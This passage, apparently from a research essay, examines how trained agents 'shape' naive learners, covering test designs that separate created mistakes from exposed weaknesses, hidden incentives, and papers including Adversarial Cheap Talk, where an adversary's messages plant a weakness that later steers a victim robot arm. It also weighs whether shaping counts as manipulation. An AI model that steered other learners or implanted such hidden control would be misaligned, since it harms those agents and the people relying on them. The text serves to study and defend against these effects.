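| **Created mistake: learner** | 2 | −0.6 | 1 | 2 |
| **Created mistake: twin** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Loss without a mistake: learner** | 2 | 0.9 | 2 | 2 |
| **Loss without a mistake: twin** | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Payoffs during contact, which most shaping papers report, don't reliably distinguish a created mistake from an exposed weakness. The learner does worst where the shaper taught it nothing, and it falls furthest behind its twin (by 2.1 points) where it makes no mistake. The test after contact isn't enough on its own either, because the learner scores 1 whether its weakness is old or new. Identifying a created mistake requires comparing all the measurements. In that case, the learner's test score falls from 2 to 1 while its twin's stays at 2.

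The twin is necessary because learners can get worse without a shaper. The naive language models in matching pennies, for example, at first became predictable just by playing each other. If the twin's score had also fallen from 2 to 1, the fault would be new, but the shaping would not have caused it.

The choice of test also matters. If the test seller asked 8, the learner that gave in to the shaper would make a good purchase that its twin would miss, because the twin still refuses anything above 7. The learner that lost the most relative to its twin would then have the better policy.

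More training repairs every fault in this example. If the created mistake had remained, the learner's score in the last column would have stayed at 1.

None of this shows whether the learner's update rule caused the mistake, because the learner and its twin share the same rule. To find out, researchers would have to give another copy a different rule and see whether the shaper could still teach it to buy at 12.

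### The objection that every opponent teaches

A learner updates after playing anyone, so every opponent affects what it learns. In the two-move cycle in matching pennies, a player with no plan made the same moves as a shaper, so the learner would end up with the same parameters either way. It may therefore seem arbitrary to call only one of them a shaper.

Someone watching a single game might indeed be unable to tell them apart. The difference lies in what their training rewards. As before, let θ¹ be the shaper's parameters, θ²ₜ the learner's parameters in episode t, and V¹ the shaper's payoff. When the shaper's policy changes slightly, its total payoff over the run changes by

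Σₜ ∂V¹/∂θ¹ + Σₜ (dθ²ₜ/dθ¹)ᵀ ∂V¹/∂θ²ₜ.

The left-hand sum is the change in payoff if the learner's parameters in each episode stay as they were. The right-hand sum is the payoff that comes from changes in the learner's parameters. An agent trained to best-respond to the current learner gets credit only for the left-hand sum, while a shaper trained over the whole run gets credit for both.

The two objectives lead to different behaviour when steering requires giving up immediate reward. In the invented example, the shaper gives up 4 points a round for 20 rounds by charging 5 instead of 9. A seller trained on each round's revenue would never do this. Over all 100 rounds, the shaper averages 10.6 in revenue a round and the other seller averages 9, so the discount raises the shaper's average only because it changes what the buyer does later.

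#### Incentives that training can hide or reveal

Researchers have drawn similar distinctions for other AI systems. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) considers a recommendation system that its designers judge by how accurately it predicts users' clicks. The system can score well by learning to predict better, or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is the paper's term for a change in a system's data that the system itself causes. An incentive to cause such a change is "hidden" if the system behaves as though the incentive didn't exist, but a different training set-up can reveal it.

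Lengthening a game-playing agent's horizon seems to be a change of this kind. A learner's future mistakes benefit its opponent whether or not the opponent is trained to pursue them. An agent trained to maximize its reward in each episode separately has no reason to pursue them, but one trained to maximize its total reward over a hundred episodes does.

A common formal tool here is the "instrumental control incentive". *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains it by imagining that an agent could choose its action's effect on one thing separately from the action's other effects. If that choice would affect how well the agent does, the agent has an incentive to control that thing. For a shaper, that thing is the learner's next parameters. Choosing them would help an agent trained over the whole run, but not one trained only on the current episode.

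*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) uses this idea to remove unwanted incentives. It trains an agent only on the effects its actions have through chosen causal paths. Anything the agent should have no reason to control, which the paper calls a delicate state, takes the value it would naturally have had.

The same method could supply the missing opponent for the shaping tests. In each episode, researchers could score the agent against a version of the learner that had played with a standard player until then. The agent would have the same network, memory and opportunities for practice as a shaper, but it would not be rewarded for changing the learner. It would still affect the learners it actually played with, but only by accident. If those learners developed the same faults as a shaper's partners, the incentive to shape could not be the cause.

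#### Teaching without playing

In *Adversarial Cheap Talk*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) let an adversary do nothing except attach messages to what a learner, the "victim", observed. The messages had no effect on the victim's rewards or on what its actions did. The adversary couldn't see those actions, and it had to use the same rule for choosing messages throughout the victim's training. After each full training run, the researchers adjusted the rule and started again with new victims.

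A victim is immune to the adversary's messages if it keeps a separate record for each situation and starts out treating all messages alike. Neural networks aren't immune, because learning about one situation also changes how they respond in others. During training, adversaries lowered the victim's payoffs when rewarded for its failure and raised them when rewarded for its success.

In another version, the adversary prepared the victim for later control while the victim was learning to move a robot arm to a blue circle. After training, a second set of messages could make the victim reach for a yellow circle instead. Lu and colleagues tested the second message policy on newly trained victims that it had not practised on.

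This is good evidence that one agent can create a weakness in another through learning. The adversary could gain nothing by using its messages to block or outplay the victim, and the opening for later control came from the victim's training. But the immune learners also support the view that the learning rule is at fault, since the attack depends on how the victim generalises. And because the second set of messages came from the same adversary, the experiment doesn't show how the victim would fare with other agents.

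#### Is shaping manipulation?

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) proposes four aspects for deciding whether an AI system manipulates people: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. It defines incentives using the same idea of instrumental control. The paper is about influence on humans, but its four aspects also help classify cases of shaping.

A system trained over many of a learner's updates has an incentive to change the learner, but it is harder to establish that the system intends to. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) quotes a definition under which a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. LOLA fits this fairly well during training, because it calculates the learner's next step and chooses its own update accordingly. A trained M-FOS network fits less clearly. Its training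 favoured policies that steer the learner, but the network might just be repeating behaviour that worked.

Covertness is less useful for telling the two apart, because all shaping is hidden from a naive learner, including shaping that helps it. Exploitation does not require secrecy either. The best responder that faced M-FOS could see the shaper's next policy in advance and still got the smaller share. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* also warns against tying manipulation too closely to covertness, although it accepts that the two often go together.

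An agent's incentive to influence another does not determine whether the other is harmed. The language-model shaper in Stag Hunt had the same kind of incentive to influence its partner as the shapers in the exploitative games, but it left its partner better off. Two naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma teach each other to defect, although neither has an incentive to change the other.
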